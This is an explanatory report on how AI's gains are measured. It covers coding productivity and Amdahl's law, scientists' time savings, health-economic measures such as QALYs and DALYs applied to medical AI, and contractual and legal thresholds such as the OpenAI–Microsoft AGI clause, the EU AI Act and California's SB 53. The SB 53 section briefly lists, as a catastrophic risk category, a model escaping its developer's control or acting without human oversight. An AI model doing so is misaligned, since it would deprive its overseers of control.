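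Anthropic's best-known figure for its own engineers measures the volume of code. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of its planned share sale, reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude writes about 90% of that code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), so the figure is largely Claude's output divided by the number of engineers. On GitHub, a 17-fold rise in lines of code accompanied a 30% rise in releases. Anthropic may well have gained much more than 30%, but the volume of code can't show whether it did.

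### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A large gain in one part of a job can shrink to a small gain overall. If AI speeds up only part of the work, then:

overall speed = 1 ÷ (share of work not sped up + share sped up ÷ speed-up)

Suppose coding takes up 36% of the work of producing software and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. Overall, the work becomes 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8), or about 1.30, times as fast. The 36% was chosen to match the 30% rise in releases, so this is an illustration, not Demirer and colleagues' explanation. The formula is known as Amdahl's law. Dubach (2026) applies it to software in a blog post and puts coding at 25–35% of the work. With that share, a 2.8-fold speedup in coding would increase overall speed by 19–29%.

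If coding became instantaneous, the whole process in the 36% example would be only 1.56 times as fast, because the other 64% of the work would remain. If extra checking of AI-written code made the rest of the work take 10% longer, the overall gain would fall from 30% to 20%.

Demirer and colleagues use a different model, in which the code that AI produces and the human effort that follows are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This number describes how easily one input can replace another, and zero would mean not at all. A simplified version with a single stage, and equal weight on code (C) and human effort (H), looks like this:

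output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When both inputs are 1, output is 1. Raising the code input, C, to 2.8 while people work as before raises output to 1.24, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it only to 1.26. Doubling both inputs doubles output. In this model, a company that already has plenty of AI-written code gains almost nothing from more of it until it speeds up the human stages. The company that He and colleagues studied sped up those stages partly by letting software approve code that people used to read.

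### Seven hours saved and a longer queue

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and found an average saving of nearly seven hours a week from using AI. *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that this average covers only the scientists who reported a net saving. If a fifth of scientists saved no time, the average for all of them would be about five and a half hours.

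In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time verifying the AI's output. The survey drew on online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Like METR's developers, the respondents also had difficulty imagining a week without AI.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Around 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a month will still run ten if AI doubles the number of ideas it has. A longer backlog would be a good sign if the laboratory chose better experiments from it, as it might, but Codreanu and colleagues also report a shift towards safer questions.

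*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. In the study's survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They may be right, but so far this is only a forecast by people who had signed up for the product and so probably liked it. METR's experts also confidently forecast a speedup that did not occur.

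### Company profits

Among business respondents, 80% say AI has made them personally more productive, but only 37% attribute any of their organization's operating profit to it. The figures come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. The 37% share was about the same as the year before, although more organizations were using AI on a large scale. About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its impact significant.

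Both answers are opinions. An executive who says that AI added to profit has to estimate what profit would have been without it, which is harder than estimating how long a report would have taken. The 37% is also a share of organizations, regardless of how much each one gained, so it could stay flat while their gains grew.

The two answers can both be true. If an analyst saves five hours a week and uses them to polish slides, she may consider herself more productive without any change in profit. If she writes more reports and every competitor does the same, prices may fall and clients will get most of the benefit. Costs also reduce the gains, and about 20% of respondents said that AI's running costs had limited their use of it. Some gains may be hard to see in the accounts so far. For example, 32% said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build its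 own with AI.

Gains from one kind of work are even harder to detect across a whole economy. If work that makes up 5% of the economy becomes 30% more productive, the same formula gives a one-time productivity gain of about 1.2% for the economy as a whole. Nadella's benchmark of 10% growth would require much larger gains every year.

### The productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked on the contrast between heavy investment in computers and sluggish productivity statistics, which economists call the productivity paradox. Anthis and colleagues write that general-purpose technologies have often taken a long time to produce large gains, as computers did after their wide introduction in the 1970s and 1980s. One explanation is that statistics miss new kinds of value. Another is that a technology needs complementary investments before it raises productivity. Research cited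 by He and colleagues shows that computers raised productivity only where companies had also reorganized their work, trained people in new skills and let lower-level staff make more decisions.

The same thing may be happening with AI. A company that gives its developers coding agents but keeps its old review process will have a queue of unreviewed code and not much more software. The gain is small because of how the company is organized, and an AI model twice as capable might only lengthen the queue. Developers in METR's trial were slower with AI, and capability wasn't the only limit there either. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution by itself for tasks in some of the same projects, although it tended to leave out tests and documentation.

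People can use this argument to excuse any disappointing result. It is more useful if they use it to make a prediction, for example that gains will grow as people gain experience and organizations adapt. The evidence for this is mixed. At the company with the doubling target, developers who used AI more gained more, but this may be because productive developers use it more. Measured from the month each developer started, the average gain was 1.32 times after three months, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine, which is a small rise. In McKinsey's survey, the companies that profited most were more likely to have redesigned their work around AI, but companies profiting that much were no more common than a year earlier.

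A better test would keep the organization the same and change the model. If output jumped, the old model's capability had been holding it back. He and colleagues tried something like this by checking whether AI users pulled ahead of their coworkers after each of three major model releases. They found no clear extra gain, but the estimates were imprecise because only 36 developers in the sample were still working without AI after the last release.

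## How gains in healthy life are measured

A clinic that adopts AI can count the hours its doctors save, but its patients will care more about whether they live longer or feel better. Health economists combine length and quality of life in the health-adjusted life year (HALY), a year of life weighted by the person's health during it. Its two main forms are the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which measures the health people have or gain, and the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which measures the health they lose.

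### Years multiplied by weights

To count QALYs, an analyst splits a life into periods, multiplies the length of each by a quality weight and adds up the results:

QALYs = sum over all periods of (years lived × quality weight)

Full health has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0. A woman who lives for four years at 0.9 and two more at 0.5 has 3.6 + 1.0 = 4.6 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). If a treatment kept her at 0.9 for all six years, she would have 5.4, a gain of 0.8 QALYs, which is equivalent to just under ten extra months in full health.

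DALYs add the years people lose by dying early to the health they lose while ill:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a condition × disability weight)

The disability weight uses the opposite scale, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose a man lives for ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 and dies at 60, when he could have expected to reach 80. He has lost 20 years to early death and the equivalent of 2 to illness, for a total of 22 DALYs.

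Global health researchers often use disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) to compare how much harm different diseases do, and a good health programme averts DALYs. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* (El Arab and Al Moosa, 2025) includes a model of a tuberculosis clinic in Karachi where AI reads chest X-rays to pick out the patients who most need a laboratory test. The estimated cost was about $39 to $40 per DALY averted. A DALY averted and a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained are both roughly a year of full health, but their weights come from different surveys, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

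### Where the weights come from

In Britain, the weights usually start with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L. Patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each on a five-level scale, which gives 3,125 possible combinations. A scoring table called a value set converts each combination into a weight by subtracting an amount for each problem, according to *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) from ISPOR, the professional society for health economics. The amount depends on how bad the general public considers the problem.

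For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults using a method called time trade-off. In its usual form, people imagine ten years in poor health and say how many years in full health would be just as good. Someone who answers seven gives the state a weight of 0.7. Each person valued ten states, and a statistical model estimated the rest. The worst state had a weight of −0.567, below the usual range of 0 to 1, which means that people on average thought it worse than death.

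Researchers have mostly set the DALY's weights by describing two people's health problems to members of the public and asking which person is healthier.

New weights can change a treatment's value even if its effects stay the same. ISPOR also summarizes a study in which Biz and colleagues applied the new British weights to 39 past decisions by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). NICE advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth their cost. The QALY gains from cancer drugs rose by 12.5% on average, while the gains from non-cancer treatments that improve life without extending it fell by 37.5%.

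When the public rates life with an illness more highly, the measured benefit of some drugs falls and that of others rises. Suppose, for example, that the public used to rate life with a painful condition at 0.5 and now rates it at 0.65. A drug that raises patients to 0.9 used to gain them 0.4 QALYs a year and now gains them 0.25, a fall of 37.5%. If the public also rates life after cancer treatment at 0.9 instead of 0.8, each year of life that a cancer drug adds counts as 0.9 QALYs instead of 0.8, a rise of 12.5%.

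A 37.5% fall in QALYs raises the cost of each one by 60%, close to the 59% average rise that NICE reported for medicines that don't affect how long people live. NICE had adopted the new weights by late August, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), a post for the drug industry's trade body. The trade body worries that some patients will lose access to treatments. The industry has an obvious interest, but the arithmetic supports its concern. An AI tool that finds cancers early will probably look better under the new weights, while one that helps people manage pain may look worse.

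### What a QALY costs

A health service with a fixed budget wants to know how much health it gets for its money:

cost per QALY = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

"Extra" means compared with the care patients would otherwise have had. Suppose a health service pays £200,000 to screen 10,000 people with an AI tool, and 20 of them get treatment they would have missed. If each gains one year of life at a weight of 0.8, the total gain is 16 QALYs, at £12,500 each. The table changes one assumption at a time.

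| Assumption | QALYs gained | QALYs per person screened | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people get treatment | 16 | 0.0016 | £12,500 |
| Only 5 of the 20 get treatment | 4 | 0.0004 | £50,000 |
| Doctors would have found 8 of the 20 anyway | 9.6 | 0.00096 | about £20,800 |
| False alarms lead to £50,000 of extra tests | 16 | 0.0016 | about £15,600 |
| The extra year of life comes 20 years later | about 8 | 0.0008 | about £24,900 |

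The last row reflects discounting, in which economists give future health less weight than present health. At 3.5% a year, a QALY gained in 20 years counts about half as much as one gained today. This matters for screening because the health service pays now and patients may benefit decades later. The table leaves out the cost of treating the 20 people, which a real evaluation would include.

An AI model that flags 20 patients is equally good whether all 20 are treated or only five. The number could fall that far without any dramatic failure. If doctors act on 63% of the alerts, 63% of those patients turn up for further tests, and 63% of those tested accept treatment, only about five of the 20 will be treated.

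NICE now uses a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY in its technology appraisals, most of which concern medicines. AI tools usually go through a separate HealthTech programme, whose manual gives a range of £20,000 to £30,000 (NICE, 2025). NICE has proposed raising this range too, but the government makes that decision. At £12,500 per QALY, the screening tool would look like good value in either programme, and at £50,000 it would be above both ranges. At £24,900, it would be just below the range for medicines but within the HealthTech range, so a HealthTech committee would want additional reasons to recommend it.

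Analysts also express the result in money, as net monetary benefit:

net monetary benefit = (QALYs gained × threshold) − extra cost

At a threshold of £25,000, the 16 QALYs are worth £400,000, so the screening programme has a net benefit of £200,000, or £20 per person screened. With only four QALYs, it has a net loss of £100,000.

### Most reported gains come from models

Published evaluations of medical AI are mostly favourable. *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 48 of them, mostly of tools that help to diagnose disease or predict who will develop it. The review collected 46 base-case results (the analysts' main estimates). AI saved money in 26 of these, and in another 15 it cost more but met the analysts' own standard of value. Together, these two groups make up 89% of the results.

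The health gains were small. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.001 to 0.019 QALYs per person, or about nine hours to a week of full health. These are averages over everyone who used the tool. In the screening example, 20 people gain 0.8 QALYs each and the other 9,980 gain nothing. Small average gains can still be worth paying for if the tool is cheap, and the median cost in the review was $10.20 per person.

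However, Zhang and colleagues found that 84% of the evaluations relied on modelling to estimate these gains, and only 16% on trials or studies of the tool's impact in practice. In its HealthTech manual, NICE explains that trials of diagnostic tests are unusual, so analysts have to link evidence from different sources. They might combine a study of how often the software detects a disease, an assumption about what doctors do after a detection, and a study of how much early treatment helps. This is reasonable when the benefits take decades to appear, but the estimate is only as reliable as its least reliable source or assumption.

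Only 12% of the evaluations took account of whether people followed the AI's advice. In the screening example, whether people follow the advice could make the difference between a cost of £12,500 and £50,000 per QALY.

Zhang and colleagues saw signs that evaluations systematically overstate AI's benefits. Evaluations that compared AI with the best alternative instead of ordinary care found a net benefit $665 lower per person, while the median across the review was $212. Evaluations that followed official guidance on methods found gains 0.010 QALYs smaller, a difference larger than the median gain of 0.006. They also worry that commercially funded evaluations reported $248 more net benefit than publicly funded ones, but the evidence for this difference is weak because the confidence interval runs from −$972 to $1,469.

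The review covers work up to 2023, before many evaluations of generative AI had appeared. A newer review, *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* (Gao, Hong and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar pattern across 40 evaluations published up to July 2026. AI saved money in 21 and was cost-effective in another 17. All but one of the 32 evaluations of screening and diagnosis used models, and 21 of the 40 did not report checking whether their model was valid. A few counted the AI as free, in one case because patients paid for it instead of the insurer.

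One of the two unfavourable results came from a trial that compared PARO, a robotic companion seal for people with dementia, with a plush toy that had no AI. The robot cost much more and brought only marginal health gains. The other unfavourable result was for an eye-screening tool in a place where people who could read the scans were cheap to hire.

### Finding an irregular heartbeat

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, raises the risk of a stroke, and many people don't know they have it. Hill and colleagues modelled a British programme in which software would search primary care records for people aged 50 or over who were likely to have it, so that clinics could test them first. El Arab and Al Moosa report an estimated cost of £4,847 to £5,544 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), with fewer tests than usual screening methods.

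That is a good result even by the stricter HealthTech range. If costs stayed the same, the cost per QALY would pass £20,000 only if the health gain were less than 28% of the estimate. In the screening example the gain shrank to 25%, so this could happen, but the estimate has more room for error than most.

The estimate is still a projection over patients' lifetimes, made without following the patients to count their strokes. It comes from a Markov model, in which the analyst divides people into states such as "well", "after a stroke" and "dead", then uses fixed probabilities to move them between states at regular intervals. El Arab and Al Moosa warn that evaluations of this kind often leave out infrastructure and other indirect costs, so they may overstate the benefits.

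NICE often lets hospitals use a tool while researchers collect the missing evidence. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, by Harmala, Unwin and colleagues, counted 236 digital technologies in 33 NICE evaluations between 2010 and 2026. Of the 27 published evaluations, 23 recommended at least some of the products, often on condition that more evidence followed. In 15, NICE still lacked essential data on whether the products worked well enough or for long enough. In October, National Health Executive's *NICE backs AI prostate cancer detection tools for NHS use* reported that NICE's draft guidance recommended using five AI tools that help radiologists read prostate scans while evidence is collected over two years.

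### When a chatbot knows the answer

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomized study led from the University of Oxford, shows that people can make poor medical decisions even when the model they consult has the relevant knowledge. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to work through as if the symptoms were their own. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use.

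| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models working alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. They often left out details the model needed or didn't follow a correct suggestion. Bean, Payne and colleagues also tried a cheap way to test a chatbot, having a second AI play the patient. Neither these simulated patients nor a standard benchmark of medical knowledge predicted how badly real people would do.

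An economist who put the 94.9% into a linked model, assuming that patients would identify every condition the chatbot could, would overstate how many people found the right condition by a factor of almost three. Even 34.5% would overstate the benefit, because the control group did at least as well without the chatbots.

The participants were healthy volunteers reading about symptoms, and someone in real pain might ask better questions or give up sooner. The models tested are also about two years old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, which would help more than extra medical knowledge because the tested models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time.

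### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Results can be better when a professional uses the AI. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to study an assistant called AI Consult. The software checks a clinician's notes and decisions during the visit and raises an alert if it finds a possible mistake, but the clinician still decides what to do. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares clinicians with and without access to it across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.

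Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. Korom and colleagues estimate that using it throughout Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. Penda had to actively encourage its clinicians to use the tool, so a clinic that only installed the software might see less benefit.

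An error rate is much closer to patients' health than an exam score, but it is still only a proxy for harm. When Penda asked patients afterwards how they were, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily have been due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a useful tool's effect would be hard to detect with this measure.

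Converting the errors into QALYs requires knowing how much health patients lose to each one. If preventing a diagnostic error gained the average patient 0.01 QALYs, or about three and a half days of full health, preventing 22,000 a year would gain 220 QALYs. If it gained 0.0001, the total would be about two. A missed case of malaria and a mislabelled rash both count as errors, and the total depends heavily on how common each kind is. OpenAI helped run the study, which tested a tool built on its own model, although the doctors who judged the visits were independent.

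### Health goals as AI benchmarks

StartUp Health (2026) has called for AI developers to compete in a "Health Moonshots Race", pursuing dozens or hundreds of public health goals alongside their usual test scores. It suggests reducing the burden of diabetes, detecting Alzheimer's disease earlier and adding years "lived well". StartUp Health invests in health companies and sells memberships to founders and funders, so it would gain if more money and talent moved into the field.

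Its list includes both capabilities, such as diagnostic accuracy, and outcomes, such as healthy lifespan. A developer can test diagnostic accuracy in an afternoon, but the Oxford-led study found that an accurate model may not help the person using it. Healthy lifespan is something people care about, but it changes slowly and for many reasons. If a country lost fewer DALYs to diabetes over ten years, better drugs and cheaper vegetables might have contributed more than any AI model.

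A developer could use both kinds of measure for the same product by publishing its accuracy at launch, then paying for a trial to find out whether patients do better. Penda and OpenAI partly did this in their study by counting errors and asking patients how they felt.

### Do QALYs value disabled people's lives less?

Disability rights advocates object to the weights themselves. Suppose a drug costs £240,000 and adds ten years to a patient's life. Someone in full health would gain 10 QALYs at £24,000 each, while someone with a permanent disability and a weight of 0.6 would gain 6 QALYs at £40,000 each. If the limit were £35,000 per QALY, the health service would pay for the first patient and not the second, although both would live ten years longer. NICE judges treatments for groups of patients, not individuals, but the same calculation would apply to a drug for a condition that causes lasting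 disability.

The US Congress has acted on this objection. *From QALYs to Equal Value Life Years* (Martin and Neumann, 2025) explains that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 restricts the use of certain measures by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The restricted measures are those that treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as "of lower value". The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 applies similar wording to Medicare's drug price negotiations. In February 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have extended the ban to all federal agencies and some privately run public plans, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Private insurers may still use QALYs.

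Joshua Cohen, a health economist at Tufts Medical Center, told Managed Healthcare Executive that critics misread the measure. He says a QALY measures what a treatment can restore, not the value of a sick person's life, and that people in poor health have the most to gain. A treatment that raises someone from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.4 QALYs a year, while someone who starts at 0.9 can gain at most 0.1.

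This answer works well for treatments that relieve a condition. It doesn't work for the case the critics have in mind, a treatment that extends life but leaves the disability unchanged. The lower weight then reduces the value of every added year, and the patient has no way to raise that weight.

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses drug prices in the United States, introduced an alternative that counts every added year of life equally, whatever the patient's health. Cohen discusses a version called the equal value of life years gained, and he points out that it puts no value on relieving pain. The difference shows up clearly in three simple cases:

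| Treatment | QALYs gained | Equal value of life years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 years for a patient in full health | 10 | 10 |
| Adds 10 years for a patient with a weight of 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| Relieves arthritis for 10 years, raising the weight from 0.6 to 0.9 | 3 | 0 |

Martin and Neumann describe a narrower fault in the institute's equal value life year (evLY). The measure scores a treatment no higher for improving the quality of the years it adds, so a drug that gave people ten healthy years would score the same as one that gave them ten years in pain.

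Few researchers have adopted the evLY. Martin and Neumann searched for work on the United States published since 2020 and found 60 results that mentioned the evLY and 3,568 that mentioned QALYs. They suggest that companies keep using QALYs because most other countries and American private insurers allow them. The institute has reported both measures since 2019. If a treatment looks good on one and poor on the other, an insurer can at least see that the result depends on how the measure treats disability or pain.

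## What contracts, laws and safety rules use as a threshold

A contract that ends when some event occurs needs a yes-or-no answer about whether it has occurred, even when measures conflict. The event or level that triggers an obligation is called a threshold. From 2019 to 2026, the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used AGI as a threshold, one of the most valuable in the technology industry.

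### From "pre-AGI" technology to $100 billion

In July 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing. The obvious way to earn it was to build a product, but the company said this would have meant "changing our focus" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI chose instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

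Microsoft got early access to whatever OpenAI built short of AGI, which in 2019 must have looked like everything OpenAI would build for a long time. OpenAI got capital and kept AGI itself out of the licence. But the only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's Charter, which described it as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and nobody could have used that to name the day a system became AGI.

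In 2023, the two companies agreed on a more concrete threshold. According to a report by The Information, which Willison quotes, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors. Those profits came to about $100 billion. The Decoder describes the profit requirement as an addition to the Charter's standard, so a system would have had to meet both.

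The $100 billion threshold for AGI came from the capped returns OpenAI had promised its investors. If it had promised half as much, the threshold would have been $50 billion, even though its models would have been the same.

The new wording protected Microsoft against an early exit by OpenAI, whose systems would first have to be able to earn enough to pay the early investors in full. Microsoft's claims would still end at some point, but not soon. The Decoder notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Even if it had then earned $20 billion a year, it would not have reached $100 billion until the end of 2033.

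A profit figure is much easier to check than a comparison with human workers, because accountants already have rules for calculating profit. However, the reported wording referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI might have claimed AGI before earning the money, and the companies would then have been arguing about a forecast.

The $100 billion profit threshold also no longer measured intelligence. Profit depends on prices, competitors and the cost of chips, so a price war could have delayed "AGI" by years while the models kept improving. The name "AGI" was misleading, but the threshold itself wasn't necessarily a mistake. Microsoft wanted to know when the early investors could get their full return, and $100 billion in profits measures that reasonably well.

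### The expert panel and the end of the clause

Nolan (2025) reports in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early, based on one impressive model. The reports don't explain how far the profit condition would have prevented this.

The companies then agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. The table compares the October terms (Microsoft, 2025) with those that replaced them six months later (Microsoft, 2026).

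| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Licence no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not covered in the announcement |
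| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Share of revenue until the panel verified AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever the technical progress |

In October Microsoft gained a check on OpenAI's judgement and a licence that would outlast AGI, so it would lose much less than before if OpenAI declared AGI. It also took a 27% stake worth about $135 billion. OpenAI gained Microsoft's agreement to a corporate restructuring that some of its investors' money depended on, and it could now buy computing without first offering the business to Microsoft. The analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that Microsoft had given up an exclusivity it was already struggling to deliver, in return for "technological certainty and long-term IP access".

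OpenAI and Microsoft assigned the panel to verify AGI without publicly naming its members or criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticizes them for this and for keeping the process in the hands of those with the most at stake. Altman and Nadella, who had both belittled AGI milestones earlier that year, recorded a podcast together about the deal. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that they shared no definition or timeline.

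Even with completely independent experts, the result could have depended on the choice of criteria, because GPT-5 would not have met some definitions of AGI but might have met others.

On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to clarify that OpenAI's new partners had not changed the two companies' existing agreement. Microsoft's copy includes the sentence "AGI definition and processes are unchanged." The contract therefore still defined AGI, but the statement did not include the definition.

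Two months later the companies made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) take this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, so this is an inference, but Brockman's comment in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract supports it.

Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence, but its income from OpenAI no longer depended on a panel's opinion, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI got a limit on its total payments and the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud company.

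An invented example shows how a cap can compensate for the loss of the AGI clause. Suppose OpenAI owes Microsoft $10 billion a year for five years, and after each year there is a 20% chance that a panel verifies AGI and the payments stop. Microsoft can then expect

10 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴) ≈ $33.6 billion

Without an AGI clause, it would collect $50 billion. If the companies replaced the clause with a $33.6 billion cap on the total, neither would gain or lose on average, but both could plan on a known sum and would have no reason to argue about the meaning of intelligence.

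### Amazon's hidden milestone and Musk's lawsuit

AGI may also have been a condition of Amazon's investment in OpenAI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion at once, and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an IPO. In the contract Amazon filed with regulators, GeekWire found that Amazon could be forced to pay the $35 billion by either an IPO or a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition was blacked out.

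Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." That rules out a deal like Microsoft's, in which AGI would end certain rights, but not one in which AGI would trigger a payment, so the blacked-out milestone could still have been AGI.

Amazon had paid in full by the end of July without saying why, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had filed confidentially for an IPO on June 8, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026) reports, but it had not gone public. Amazon could also buy the remaining shares whenever it liked, so its payment is not evidence that OpenAI passed an AGI milestone. A later finding of AGI cannot trigger a payment that Amazon has already made.

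In his first lawsuit against OpenAI, in 2024, Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and later started a rival, asked a court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit that June and later sued in federal court. By the 2026 trial, the jury was considering whether OpenAI and two of its founders had broken the terms of a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves.

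Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and agreed that Musk had sued too late. They never reached a separate question about Microsoft's part in the alleged breach. The judge accepted their finding and dismissed the claims, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but an appeal would mainly concern when Musk should have sued, which a court could decide without taking a position on AGI.

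### Generality and computing power in the EU

Legislators have also mostly set thresholds without asking whether a system is intelligent. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on developers of "general-purpose" models, which show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. A model is presumed to belong in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

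Engineers can estimate this number in advance with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the values that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments a model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which crosses it. A developer can therefore work out whether a model will cross the threshold before testing the finished product, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

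Computing power doesn't make a narrow model general. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission treated 10²³ operations as a sign that a model which generates language, images or video is general-purpose. But in one of its examples, a model that only transcribes speech would not qualify even at 10²⁴. Officials still have to judge whether a model can do a wide enough range of tasks, but they don't need to score it on a list of mental abilities.

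Training compute is a proxy for capability, and it becomes less reliable when developers find ways to train an equally good model with less compute. It also leaves out the compute used when people run a model, such as the extra compute that raised o3's score on ARC-AGI-1.

The Act allows for such errors. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models to the category based on their benchmark results or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold. In practice, the threshold of 10²⁵ operations determines which developers must deal with the regulator first, and regulators can correct misclassifications afterwards.

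### California's three measures

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, uses a higher compute threshold and combines it with two other measures:

| What the law measures | Threshold | What the measure decides |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train a model, including later fine-tuning | More than 10²⁶ operations | Whether it is a "frontier model" |
| Annual revenue of its developer and affiliated companies | More than $500 million in the previous year | Whether the developer has the fullest set of duties |
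| Harm from a single incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Whether a risk counts as "catastrophic" |

Developers above the first two thresholds have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations but earns $100 million a year must publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a framework. A company that earns $5 billion and trains its largest model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations has no duties under SB 53, although the same model would be above Europe's systemic-risk threshold.

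California's legislators used $500 million in revenue to pick out companies that can afford the paperwork, and a company's accounts are good evidence of that. The Microsoft contract instead used profit as a stand-in for intelligence.

The third measure describes an outcome, but developers have to apply it in advance, by looking for a foreseeable and material risk that their model will contribute to harm on that scale. The law counts only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

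The harm must come from one incident, so two unrelated incidents that each killed 30 people would not qualify. A gradual loss of jobs would not qualify either, however large. These limits exclude a lot of possible damage, but they let a developer, a regulator and a court look for the same thing.

### "Super Intelligence" in name only

President Trump's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) changed the federal government's word for AI. Since September 29, agencies have had to use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are.

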